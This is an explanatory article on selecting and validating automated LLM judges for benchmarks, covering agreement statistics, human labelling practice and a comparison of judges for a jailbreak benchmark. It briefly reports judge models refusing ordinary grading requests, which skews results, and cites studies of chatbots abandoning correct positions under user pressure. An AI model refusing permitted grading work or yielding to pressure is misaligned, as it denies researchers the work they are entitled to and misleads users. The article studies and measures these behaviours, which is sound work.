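# Choosing an automated judge for a research benchmark: agreement with human labels, open-weight and proprietary models, and publishing the validation data

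## What an automated judge does in a benchmark and why the choice matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. If the tasks are multiple-choice questions, a short program can check the answers against a key. But much of what people now want to measure has no answer key. A scientific explanation or a spreadsheet for a finance department can succeed or fail in many ways, so someone has to read it to assess its quality. Experts are slow and expensive, so many benchmark builders instead use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A model in this role is called a judge. The judge includes the model's prompt and settings, because the same model can mark differently under different instructions.

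### One answer, from task to leaderboard

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from requests that employees of an AI startup sent to their company's agent, a system that can open files, run programs and save results. In one task, an agent receives two Excel files with revenue, cost, gross profit and cash flow by business line, and must produce a spreadsheet that checks and analyses the figures. Many cells in one file contain only the error code "Err:504", but the other file has normal values, so a careful worker would compare the two.

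The evaluated system is the model or agent whose answers the benchmark scores. Here it was Claude Haiku 4.5 running inside the agent software Claude Code. It produced a workbook with two sheets and reported that all the gross-profit figures were accurate. Software then turned the workbook into page images, and the judge scored these against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Accuracy against the source files counted for 30% of the score, instruction-following, coverage and practical usefulness for 20% each, and coherence for 10%. The rubric also listed facts about this task, such as the error cells and the request for a cash-flow analysis.

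The judge gave the workbook 0.66 out of 1. According to its comment, the numbers broadly matched the sources, but the workbook did not deal with the error cells and left out the cash-flow analysis. This score is a verdict, the judge's output for one answer. The benchmark combines verdicts with mechanical checks of whether the file opens and is the right type, then averages the results over its tasks (120 in the manually audited version). The average becomes one row of a leaderboard, where the highest of the 32 scores was 0.663.

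Many judge prompts contain a reference answer (a known correct solution) instead of a rubric. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's benchmark of expert-written science problems, uses each method for a different kind of question. On olympiad-style problems, the judge, GPT-5, checks whether the attempted answer is equivalent to the correct one. On research-style problems, it scores the attempt on a 10-point rubric, and seven points count as a success. The research scores are averages over 30 independent trials, and the top score was 25%.

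A benchmark's scores are calculated from the judge's verdicts. Averaging over 30 trials reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but it doesn't help if the judge always mislabels a certain kind of answer.

### Checking verdicts against people

To find out whether a verdict is right, people have to mark the same answer. Their verdict is the human label, usually a majority vote or a decision reached after discussion. The answers that both people and the judge have marked form the validation set. Suppose, in an invented example, that it holds 100 answers:

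| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: pass | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Human label: fail | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The judge matches the human label on 36 + 48 answers, so agreement is 84%. A judge that marked every answer as a fail would still reach 60%, so 84% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. Here it is 0.68.

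Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The judge therefore passes 48% of all answers, while people pass 40%. If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, it multiplies the real difference between their pass rates by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here J is 0.70, so a real difference of 20 points appears as 14 points.

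Two judges can agree with the correct labels equally often but make opposite kinds of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. They also varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning, which gave them 60 judges with accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3%. On the 124 answers where a few judges disagreed with a large majority, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by passing wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 erred only by failing correct ones. The correct labels came partly from the judges' own consensus, so the accuracy figures are probably too high.

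### Pass or fail, a grade, or a preference

The table above assumes a pass-or-fail verdict. A graded score carries more information, but it also gives the judge more ways to differ slightly from the human label. The benchmark *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with five experts on three kinds of verdict. Judge and experts gave exactly the same label in 92% of validity checks and 89% of verdicts on memorization, but in only 66.7% of cases on a five-level score for structure. The structure judge nevertheless scores highest on a version of kappa that penalizes near misses only lightly, at 0.84 against 0.82 and 0.77 for the other two. Exact agreement is harder to reach on a five-level scale than on a coarser one, so it makes little sense to hold both to the same cut-off.

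A benchmark builder can also turn a grade into a pass or fail, as FrontierScience does with a cutoff of seven points. This makes the leaderboard easier to read, but the result then depends heavily on whether the judge gives borderline answers six points or seven.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge needs no fixed scale, which helps when quality is easier to compare than to measure. However, the method can require many more judgments: 32 systems need 32 grades per question, but 496 comparisons if every system is compared with every other. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it gave a consistent result only 65% of the time. They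 chose to have each pair judged in both orders and to count a win only when the same answer won both times. Even a consistent preference doesn't show whether either answer was good.

### Where the practice came from

The work by Zheng and colleagues is also the usual starting point for histories of automated judges. Before it, researchers mostly scored free text with programs that count the words it shares with a reference text, which penalizes good answers that use different words. MT-Bench consisted of 80 two-part chat questions. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

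GPT-4's agreement with people depended on which models were being compared. It ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. The six models tested differed greatly in strength, whereas a leaderboard of close rivals is nearer the 70% end. GPT-4 was also less reliable at judging mathematics. With the standard prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved the problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference, it did so in only 3.

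*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a language model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human judgments.

Later work has found that agreement depends on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranks judges by kappa on three sets of test questions, and the order changes from one set to the next. In the papers that Yang and colleagues read closely, judges tracked human ratings of overall quality fairly well, but the typical correlation for fluency or coherence was around 0.4 or lower. Agreement also depends on who supplies the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with human ratings and found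 an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers.

Agreement among automated judges also does little to show that they are accurate. In a small study of European human rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges agreed with one another on how comprehensive an answer was far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale). Yet each judge correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Some of that weakness arises because the annotators agreed so little that their average is an unreliable reference. But the judges may also agree with one another only because language models are similar.

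### How the choice of judge changes the result

Zhong and colleagues tested this by giving different judges the same stored outputs from all 32 combinations of model and agent software. Stronger judge models generally gave lower scores than weaker ones, so a leaderboard that mixed scores from two judges would be meaningless. The rankings were more consistent than the scores. Capable judges kept the strong systems near the top and the weak ones near the bottom, and most of the changes were in the middle. Scores from GPT-5.4 and the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated at 0.918 for outputs judged as text and 0.866 for outputs judged as images.

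The main judge was also compared with people on 48 outputs. On the 24 text outputs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.790 with the human scores. On the 24 visual outputs, the correlation was −0.259, and the judge's average score was 0.492, compared with 0.666 from people. With so few items, the negative sign may be due to chance, but these data make a strong positive correlation unlikely. So two judges largely agreed with each other on visual outputs, even though at least one of them gave scores that had little relation to the human scores. The finance workbook that scored 0.66 was judged through this visual route.

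Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, found a similar pattern with 178 real requests to a commercial agent for scientists. Three judges from different companies graded the same 1,602 attempts by nine models. The share of attempts judged good enough to satisfy the requesting scientist without any follow-up ranged from 22.2% with the strictest judge to 48.9% with the most lenient. The order of the models barely changed between judges, except at the top. The model gpt-5.6-sol, which was also one of the judges, had the highest average across all three, but the other two judges both ranked claude-opus-5 first.

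How much the choice of judge matters depends on the claim. If one system is far ahead of another, almost any competent judge will rank it higher. But the figure in a claim such as "the best model solves a quarter of these problems" can double or halve depending on the judge. The order of systems next to each other in the ranking can also change, and claims about that order are often the ones that get announced.

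### What a benchmark builder wants from a judge

A benchmark builder wants a judge that agrees with human labels, is independent of the systems on the leaderboard, gives results other researchers can reproduce, and fits the project's budget. These goals often conflict.

It is hard to get both accuracy and independence in a judge because the strongest models are attractive judges and also the models people want ranked. GPT-5 grades answers in FrontierScience and appears on its leaderboard, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has both roles in EnterpriseClawBench.

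Repeatability depends on who controls the model. Researchers can use a proprietary judge only through its owner's service, and the owner can change or withdraw it. Anyone with the hardware can download, store and run the parameters of an open-weight judge. Either kind can have a pinned version, which is an identifier, such as a file hash or a dated snapshot, that should always return the same model. To check whether the judge has stayed the same, a benchmark builder can keep an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers to rescore whenever the judge may have changed. Other researchers also need the judge-validation data: the validation set with each person's labels, the judge's outputs, and the prompts and settings that produced them.

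The choice of judge also affects cost. Brueckner and colleagues paid $996.99 for 4,806 assessments, about 21 cents each, on top of $3,649.18 to produce the answers. A smaller judge would be cheaper, but in Narayanan's summary experiment the smallest model of one family correlated with the experts at 0.13 and the largest at 0.55. Lowering a judge's reasoning effort seems to save money without this drawback. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried it and saw no loss of accuracy on their exam questions.

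Even a judge that anyone can run is of limited use to outsiders who cannot see the answers. Zhong and colleagues keep their benchmark data private because it contains a company's internal files. Other researchers can copy the procedure, but they cannot check whether a second judge would also score the finance workbook at 0.66.

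## Building a small set of human-labelled answers

Before comparing candidate judges, a benchmark builder needs answers that people have marked. Several benchmarks from 2026 used between 90 and about 520. The right number depends on how closely matched the candidates are and on whether the builder will also use the labels to correct the scores. Whatever its size, the set's quality depends on the marking rules, the choice of answers and the people who mark them.

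### Writing the rules

The labelling rules define a pass, mainly to settle cases where two sensible people would differ. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial analysts mark model answers against a reference answer. An answer was incorrect if its final result disagreed with the reference, or if it reached the right result through wrong steps. Small rounding differences didn't matter. If an answer left out part of the reference, the analyst had to decide whether the missing part was crucial. An analyst who was unsure could lean towards "correct" or mark the answer as unsure.

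Rules that are too general leave some cases undecided. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checks the bibliography entries that AI agents write, one field at a time. A person re-marked 521 fields using the same two-question procedure as the judge and disagreed with it on 102. In 66 of those disagreements, either the entry and the reference had different publication types, or one identifier belonged to a paper's preprint and the other to its published version. If the rules had covered these two situations, and both the person and the judge had followed them, agreement would have risen from 80% to 93%.

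The judge's prompt should contain the same rules that the human labellers use, as it does in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies how chatbots respond to users who disagree with them. Otherwise some of the disagreement between the judge and the labellers comes only from their different instructions.

A short pilot can reveal gaps in the labelling rules with little effort. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), which tests whether sources support the claims in AI search answers, began by having two people label the same 49 claims. They agreed on 87.8%, which they considered good enough to continue. A builder can use disagreements like the remaining six to write the missing rules.

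### Choosing the answers

The answers should come from several systems, because a judge that correctly marks fluent answers from strong models may do worse on muddled answers from weak ones. The sample of 320 responses in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* covers different models, tasks and subject areas, and user challenges of different kinds and strengths.

The set also needs enough passes and fails. If 95% of answers are good, a random sample of 100 contains about five bad ones, which is far too few to estimate specificity. The builder can instead draw equal numbers of answers that a judge has passed and failed, as the search audit did for one of its two labellers. This changes the mix, so the builder has to record how many answers in the full benchmark each group represents. Readers need those counts to estimate agreement across the full benchmark.

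Random sampling also tends to produce easy cases. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measures whether models abandon a position when presented with counterarguments, using three labels: the model held its position, gave in partly, or gave in fully. Most disagreements between people and the judge involved the middle label, and few were between the other two. The judge would have looked much better on a validation set with few borderline answers.

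The set should also include acceptable answers that look like failures. For example, a model that politely grants that the user has a point and then repeats its original answer looks much like a model giving in. The preprint identifier above looks like a wrong citation but leads to the right work. A judge that reacts to surface features will mark the obvious cases correctly and fail on these. Confident, well-formatted wrong answers test whether the judge makes the opposite mistake and accepts a failure because it looks good. Builders who add hard cases deliberately should keep them in a separate group, because these cases are more common in the validation set than in the benchmark.

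### Labelling, adjudicating and setting a part aside

At least two people should label each answer, without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's labels or the name of the system that produced the answer. A person who has seen a verdict may go along with it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI systems, divided 90 answers into three groups of 30 and gave each group to two of its six labellers. If money is short, the second person can label only some of the answers, as in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, where 100 of 320 responses were labelled twice. The overlap shows how consistently people can apply the rules, but mistakes in the other 220 labels would go undetected.

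Labellers also need to know which tools they may use. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares a judge called JEV with GPT-6, allowed labellers to use reference material, calculators and their own code, but not AI assistants. If a labeller asks a chatbot, the label partly reflects the chatbot's judgement.

The builder should save each person's label before any discussion. A third person, or the labellers together, can then resolve disagreements. The original labels show how hard the task is for people, and other researchers will want them later. *JEV-as-a-Judge* saved human time by having a language model make the second pass. Where the model agreed with the human labeller, that label stood, and a human adjudicator decided the rest. The paper acknowledges that the model may make the same mistakes as the judges under test.

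Finally, the builder has to set aside some of the labelled answers and never tune the prompt on them. A prompt reworded until the judge matches 100 labels will suit those 100 answers, and the judge will agree with human labels more often on them than on new answers. The split should be by question or source text, because answers to the same question have a lot in common. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, put 20% of their articles and conversations in a development part and 80% in an evaluation part. They extracted the human labels for the evaluation part only after fixing all the prompts and settings.

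### Labelling where two judges disagree

A builder with two candidate judges can learn more from each human label by using the judges' verdicts to choose which answers to label. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of how compression damages financial language models. The study needed a judge for free-form numerical answers that would accept 0.146 and 14.6% as the same result.

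Two candidate judges, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro and Claude Sonnet 5, marked 3,000 answers from all the model configurations in the study. They gave the same verdict on 91.6% and disagreed on the other 252. One author then labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 answers on which the judges agreed. The author followed written rules and did not see the judges' verdicts or which configuration had produced each answer.

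The labelled set was half disagreements, whereas only 8.4% of the 3,000 answers were. So Ye and colleagues weighted the two groups by their true frequency. After that, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. The approximate counts behind these figures can be worked out from the percentages:

| | Answers | Labelled | DeepSeek right | Claude right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
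| Judges disagree | 252 | 252 | 147 | 105 |
| Judges agree | 2,748 | 252 | 2,595 | 2,595 |
| Total | 3,000 | 504 | 2,742 (91.4%) | 2,700 (90.0%) |

When two judges give the same pass-or-fail verdict, they are either both right or both wrong, so the human label can't change the difference between their totals. When they disagree, exactly one is right. DeepSeek's lead of 42 answers, or 1.4 percentage points, therefore comes entirely from the top row. A random sample of 504 answers would have contained only about 42 disagreements instead of 252, and would have been much less informative about which judge is better.

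The top row isn't enough to calculate either judge's error rate, however. If the author had not labelled any agreements and had assumed that both judges were right on all of them, DeepSeek would appear to be right on 96.5% of answers and Claude on 95.1%. The gap would still be 1.4 points, but DeepSeek's error rate would appear to be 3.5% instead of 8.6%. The difference comes from the roughly 153 answers on which both judges were wrong in the same way. This estimate is rough because it is based on only about 14 such answers in the labelled sample of agreements, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 250.

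Reweighting matters just as much, because the raw agreement figures don't describe how either judge performs on the benchmark. Before reweighting, DeepSeek matches only about 76% of the 504 human labels and Claude about 68%, because the set contains many hard cases.

The labels also showed that DeepSeek tended to be stricter than the human about accepting answers, while Claude tended to be more lenient. Ye and colleagues chose DeepSeek because its judgments were closer to the human's and it was less likely to credit a borderline answer. When they re-scored everything with Claude, the scores rose by four to fifteen points, but every statistically significant effect of the data used to guide compression kept its direction and stayed significant.

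The weak point is that only one person labelled the answers. The judges disagreed on 252 answers, and the labeller agreed with DeepSeek on 147 of them. If a second person had agreed with Claude on about 21 of those 147, or 8% of all the disputed answers, the judges would have tied. In the pilot of the search audit, two people differed on 12% of ordinary claims, and answers on which two capable judges disagree are probably harder. So DeepSeek's lead could reflect one person's reading of the rules. Having a second person label only the 252 disputed answers would have tested this with half the work of relabelling everything.

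Existing labels can also distort a comparison. *JEV-as-a-Judge* started from labelled datasets and had people re-mark the items on which either judge, JEV or GPT-6, disagreed with the label, along with control items. On the disputed items, the new labels shifted the accuracy comparison toward GPT-6 by 1.7 points in one case and 3.3 in another. Both shifts are larger than the gap between DeepSeek and Claude.

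### Why agreement among judges is no substitute

The 153 shared errors above are one reason not to treat the consensus of a panel of judges as the truth, even though human labels are expensive. Han and Kim tested a more careful use of a panel, in which disagreement among the judges shows where a rubric is unclear and a model then fixes the rubric without any human labels.

Han and Kim's panel had five judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An editor model split each rubric into small clauses, and the judges marked the development answers clause by clause. The editor then rewrote the clauses with the most disagreement. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way. Han and Kim ran this on three datasets that already had human labels: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and dialogues about general topics (USR).

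On the summaries, the judges agreed with one another more after the targeted edits. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting other clauses as a control had almost no effect on agreement, so the procedure had found clauses that the judges read differently. But the panel's ratings moved no closer to the experts' ratings. The rank correlation between them changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). It was slightly higher after the control edits (0.516) than after the targeted ones (0.494), although the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

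Han and Kim suggest this happens because, without labels, the editor has no information about which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts meant. It can still commit the whole panel to one reading, so the judges agree on what may be the wrong one.

On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria that Han and Kim had fixed in advance. But the edited criteria covered only 15% of the evaluation items in the medical conversations, so even a large effect there would have been hard to see. Another limitation is that three of the five judges, and the editor, were Claude models. The result on summaries still shows that judges can agree more with each other without becoming more accurate.

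In one test item from the same work, a medical criterion fails any answer that asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an answer made up entirely of such questions, Haiku despite correctly writing in its explanation that the answer should fail. The two judges come from different companies but made the same error, so a builder who reviewed only their disagreements would never have seen the item.

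Checking where judges disagree is a good way to find unclear rules. The builder can then use a few human labels, or the original instructions to the labellers, to decide what those rules should mean.

### Subjects that need experts

A labeller who can't tell whether an answer is right will mark it on how convincing it sounds, and so will an automated judge. Krumdick and colleagues measured this with 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the six models also served as judges.

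The judge models had answered the same questions themselves, so the researchers could compare each judge's verdicts on questions it had got right and questions it had got wrong. GPT-4o's verdicts on single answers agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.46 on questions it had got right and 0.16 on those it had got wrong. With an expert's reference answer in the prompt, these figures rose to 0.59 and 0.81 respectively. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern, rising from 0.61 and 0.13 without a reference to 0.73 and 0.69 with one. The margins of error are wide, at around 0.14 for GPT-4o on the questions it had got wrong, but the drop in agreement on such questions without a reference is too large to be noise.

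Writing its own reference didn't help GPT-4o judge answers to questions it couldn't answer itself (kappa 0.13). A wrong reference can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa across the judges was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or faulty reasoning in 15 of the GPT-4 reference answers for their 40 MT-Bench questions.

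Experts can check references drafted by a model instead of writing every one. References that GPT-4o wrote and people verified gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written ones. Checking an answer is usually quicker than writing one. Each finance question with its reference took about an hour to create, clean and verify.

Part of the benefit of a reference comes from the design, though. The labellers saw the same reference as the judge and were told to grade as if it were correct. This alone would bring the labellers' and the judge's verdicts closer together, and an error in the reference would affect both.

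Current models can answer many more questions than the 2024 judges in this work, but research benchmarks such as FrontierScience deliberately collect questions that the best models still get wrong. A judge from the same generation of models would often be marking answers to questions it can't answer itself, and the reference answers and expert labels matter most for those questions.

### When the labellers disagree

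Experts also disagree, and a judge can hardly be expected to agree with them more than they agree with one another, so agreement between labellers serves as a reference level. In *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa between the judge and the labellers was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between pairs of labellers. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 between the judge and individual experts, and from 0.62 to 0.91 between pairs of experts.

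Low agreement between human labellers is a warning. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, two people who labelled the same 30 answers reached a kappa of only 0.395 on whether the model had given in. The judge's kappa against them was 0.405 to 0.469, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But with labels this noisy, a builder can't tell a good judge from a mediocre one, and the useful response is to revisit the labelling rules.

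The judge and the human raters also have to be compared with the same kind of label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tests judges on descriptions of computer code, found that comparing a judge with a pooled human label often makes it appear to match or surpass people when the raters disagree. Suppose three people each mark 85% of answers correctly and make their errors independently. Any two of them agree 74.5% of the time, but their majority vote is right on 94% of answers because it cancels many individual errors. A judge that is right on only 80% of answers then agrees with the majority 76% of the time. It appears to beat the human level of 74.5%, although it is less accurate than each of the three people. A fair test compares the judge, and each person in turn, with labels pooled from the same number of other people.

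Labellers can disagree without either being wrong. A joke may be toxic on one reasonable reading of the rules and harmless on another, and a single labeller may accept both readings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labellers must still choose one label. Suppose, in an invented example, that 40 of 100 people consider an answer toxic, 30 consider it harmless, and 30 think either label is defensible. If the last group splits evenly, "toxic" wins by 55 to 45. If they all choose "harmless", that label wins by 60 to 40. The majority label changes even though nobody's view of the answer has. A judge that chooses differently from people in such cases will agree with them less often, even if it considers the same labels defensible.

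Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of selecting a judge across 11 labelling tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected on forced choices, where a rater must pick one label, performed up to 31% worse than those selected on sets of all the labels a rater finds reasonable. In one example about toxic comments, the judge that ranked first on label sets ranked near the bottom on forced choices. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so these results depend on simulations of which other labels people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions. The 31% is the worst case they found, and a builder shouldn't expect a loss that large on every task.

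The remedies take little effort if they are applied before labelling starts. Guerdan and colleagues recommend rules that settle every case, for example by adding a "maybe" option for answers where both labels are reasonable. If that is impossible, labellers can tick every label they would defend. For datasets that already have forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of label, forced-choice and tick-all, on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

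Krumdick and colleagues gave their labellers a "Not Sure" option. All three labels agreed on a definite verdict for 54% of the answers, while 14% had no majority or a majority of "Not Sure". The researchers left those 14% out of the analysis, which is reasonable for a study of clear-cut correctness. A benchmark builder should keep such answers in the validation set as a separate group, because the judge will have to mark similar answers in the benchmark.

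## Comparing candidate judges on a small set

Once the answers are labelled, the builder runs every candidate judge on all of them and counts each judge's errors. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes such a comparison for a benchmark that measures how often language models produce harmful content they should refuse. The judges are now old, but the set is about as large as a small team can label, and the two best candidates were almost tied.

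### Six judges and 300 answers

Each item has a request and a model's response, and the judge decides whether the response provides the harmful content. A response that does is a positive. Three experts labelled 200 items and agreed on about 95% of them. Their majority vote is the human label. Chao and colleagues took the other 100 items from an existing test set; these are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

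One candidate was a simple rule that searches for certain phrases. Three were models trained for this kind of marking: the HarmBench judge, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2. The other two were general-purpose models, OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4 and Meta's open-weight Llama-3-70B.

Chao and colleagues report each judge's agreement, its false-positive rate (the share of negatives it marks as positive) and its miss rate (the share of positives it marks as negative). These percentages imply 110 positives and 190 negatives. The counts below, derived from the percentages, reproduce every published figure except one, which is off by 0.1 points.

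| Judge | False positives (of 190) | Misses (of 110) | Agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 22 | 6 | 90.7% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 19 | 10 | 90.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 25 | 12 | 87.7% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| HarmBench judge | 51 | 14 | 78.3% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard | 17 | 67 | 72.0% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Phrase-matching rule | 122 | 10 | 56.0% | 0.22 | 0.27 |

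Llama-3-70B made 28 errors and GPT-4 made 29, which is effectively a tie. Chao and colleagues reasonably chose Llama-3-70B, mainly because anyone can download it, whereas GPT-4 was expensive and its owner could change it.

Each candidate judge combines a model with a prompt. GPT-4 used a prompt from earlier work. Llama-3-70B often refused to mark anything with that prompt, so it got its own. The smaller Llama-3-8B often refused even with the new prompt and never became a candidate. Current models still refuse some requests. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of 10,000 requests to compare pairs of chatbot answers. A benchmark builder should decide in advance how to count refusals, because excluding them makes a judge that refuses the hardest items look better.

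### Agreement, its margin of error, and kappa

Llama-3-70B marked 104 positives and 168 negatives correctly, so its agreement is 272/300, or 90.7%. A different sample of 300 answers would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed share p among n answers, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

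The interval is 86.8% to 93.5% for Llama-3-70B and 86.5% to 93.2% for GPT-4. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested many kinds of interval in simulations and recommended the kind used here for pass-or-fail data on sets of 15 to 100 items. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the items many times, gave intervals that were too narrow in nearly every setting of that size.

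The formula for kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Llama-3-70B marked 126 of the 300 items (42%) as positive, and the experts marked 36.7%. Two raters labeling at random in these proportions would both say "positive" on 15.4% of items and both say "negative" on 36.7%. Chance agreement is therefore 52.1%, and kappa is (0.907 − 0.521)/(1 − 0.521), or about 0.81.

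Kappa depends on how common positives are in the set. If only 5% of the items had been positive, and Llama-3-70B had kept the same error rates on positives and on negatives, its kappa would have been 0.41, while its agreement would hardly have changed, at 89%. So it makes little sense to compare kappas from validation sets with different shares of positives, or to require a fixed value such as 0.8 everywhere.

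Agreement and kappa also have to be computed on the same items. *Reliability without Validity* reports 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the MT-Bench comparisons, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. But the agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, so the correction for chance can't explain all of the gap.

### What a single figure leaves out

Llama Guard agreed with the experts on 72% of items and had the fewest false positives of the six judges, but it missed 67 of the 110 harmful responses (60.9%). Calling every response harmless would have given 63.3% agreement on this set, only about 9 points lower than Llama Guard. Llama Guard beats the phrase-matching rule by 16 points on agreement, but the two are almost level on J because the rule makes the opposite mistake, flagging nearly two thirds of the harmless responses.

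Much newer models can fail in the same way when positives are rare. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had three of them check a grammar benchmark of sentence pairs, one acceptable and one not. When asked to pick the better sentence, the models matched the majority of human raters on 94% to 95% of 348 English pairs. Accepting every benchmark label would have scored about 94.5%, because the human majority rejected the label on only 19 pairs. The purpose of the check was to find such pairs, and the models found between 9% and 20% of them, while a single human rater found 47%.

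The remedy is to publish the four counts, or at least both error rates, next to any summary figure.

### What the errors do to a leaderboard

The two error rates also determine how a judge distorts a benchmark's results. Suppose a share p of a system's answers is truly positive. The judge marks some of these as positive, in proportion to its sensitivity, and wrongly adds some of the remaining 1 − p, in proportion to its false-positive rate:

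judged rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

judged rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × p

The false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity, so the bracket equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is J. The judged rate is therefore J times the true rate, plus the false-positive rate. If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, subtracting one judged rate from the other cancels the false-positive rate, so the judged gap is J times the true gap.

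If two systems have true rates of 30% and 50%, Llama-3-70B would on average put them at 36.5% and 53.1%, a gap of 16.6 points, while Llama Guard would put them at 18.0% and 24.0%, a gap of 6.0 points. A builder who knows both of a judge's error rates can correct the published scores for this distortion, but the correction also magnifies random noise, especially when J is small.

Because of that noise, the number of answers a benchmark needs to establish a given true gap grows with q(1 − q)/J², where q is the judged rate. For the two systems above, it would need about five times as many answers with Llama Guard as with Llama-3-70B.

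### The case for choosing by J

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use the same derivation to argue that builders should choose the judge with the highest J. For reporting, they prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, but on a scale that looks like ordinary accuracy. Llama-3-70B has a balanced accuracy of 91.5%, GPT-4 90.5% and Llama Guard 65.1%.

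Collot and colleagues give two further reasons to use J. It doesn't change with the share of positives in the validation set, whereas agreement and kappa do. It also stays the same if the builder swaps the labels so that harmless responses count as positives. The popular F1 score changes in both cases, and it ignores the negatives that a judge marks correctly.

One of their examples has 1,000 answers, of which 83 violate a policy. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B finds 47 and raises 69 false alarms. B agrees with the human labels more often (90% against 85%), but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). A true gap of 10 points between two systems would appear as 6.1 points with A and 4.9 with B.

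Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each followed by a ranking of five systems. In 75% of the simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the systems best, compared with 68% for agreement and 62% for F1. However, they drew each simulated judge's error rates at random between 0 and 1, so many were worse than guessing. Real candidates are usually much closer together, so the choice of measure probably matters less for them.

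J also leaves out part of the noise. In the example with 83 violations, Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. But for two systems that both violate the policy about 8% of the time, q(1 − q)/J² is 0.42 for A and 0.43 for B, so the two judges need almost the same number of answers to tell the systems apart. A shows a larger gap between the systems, but its false alarms add more noise. If the systems violated the policy 30% of the time, A would need nearly a fifth fewer answers than B.

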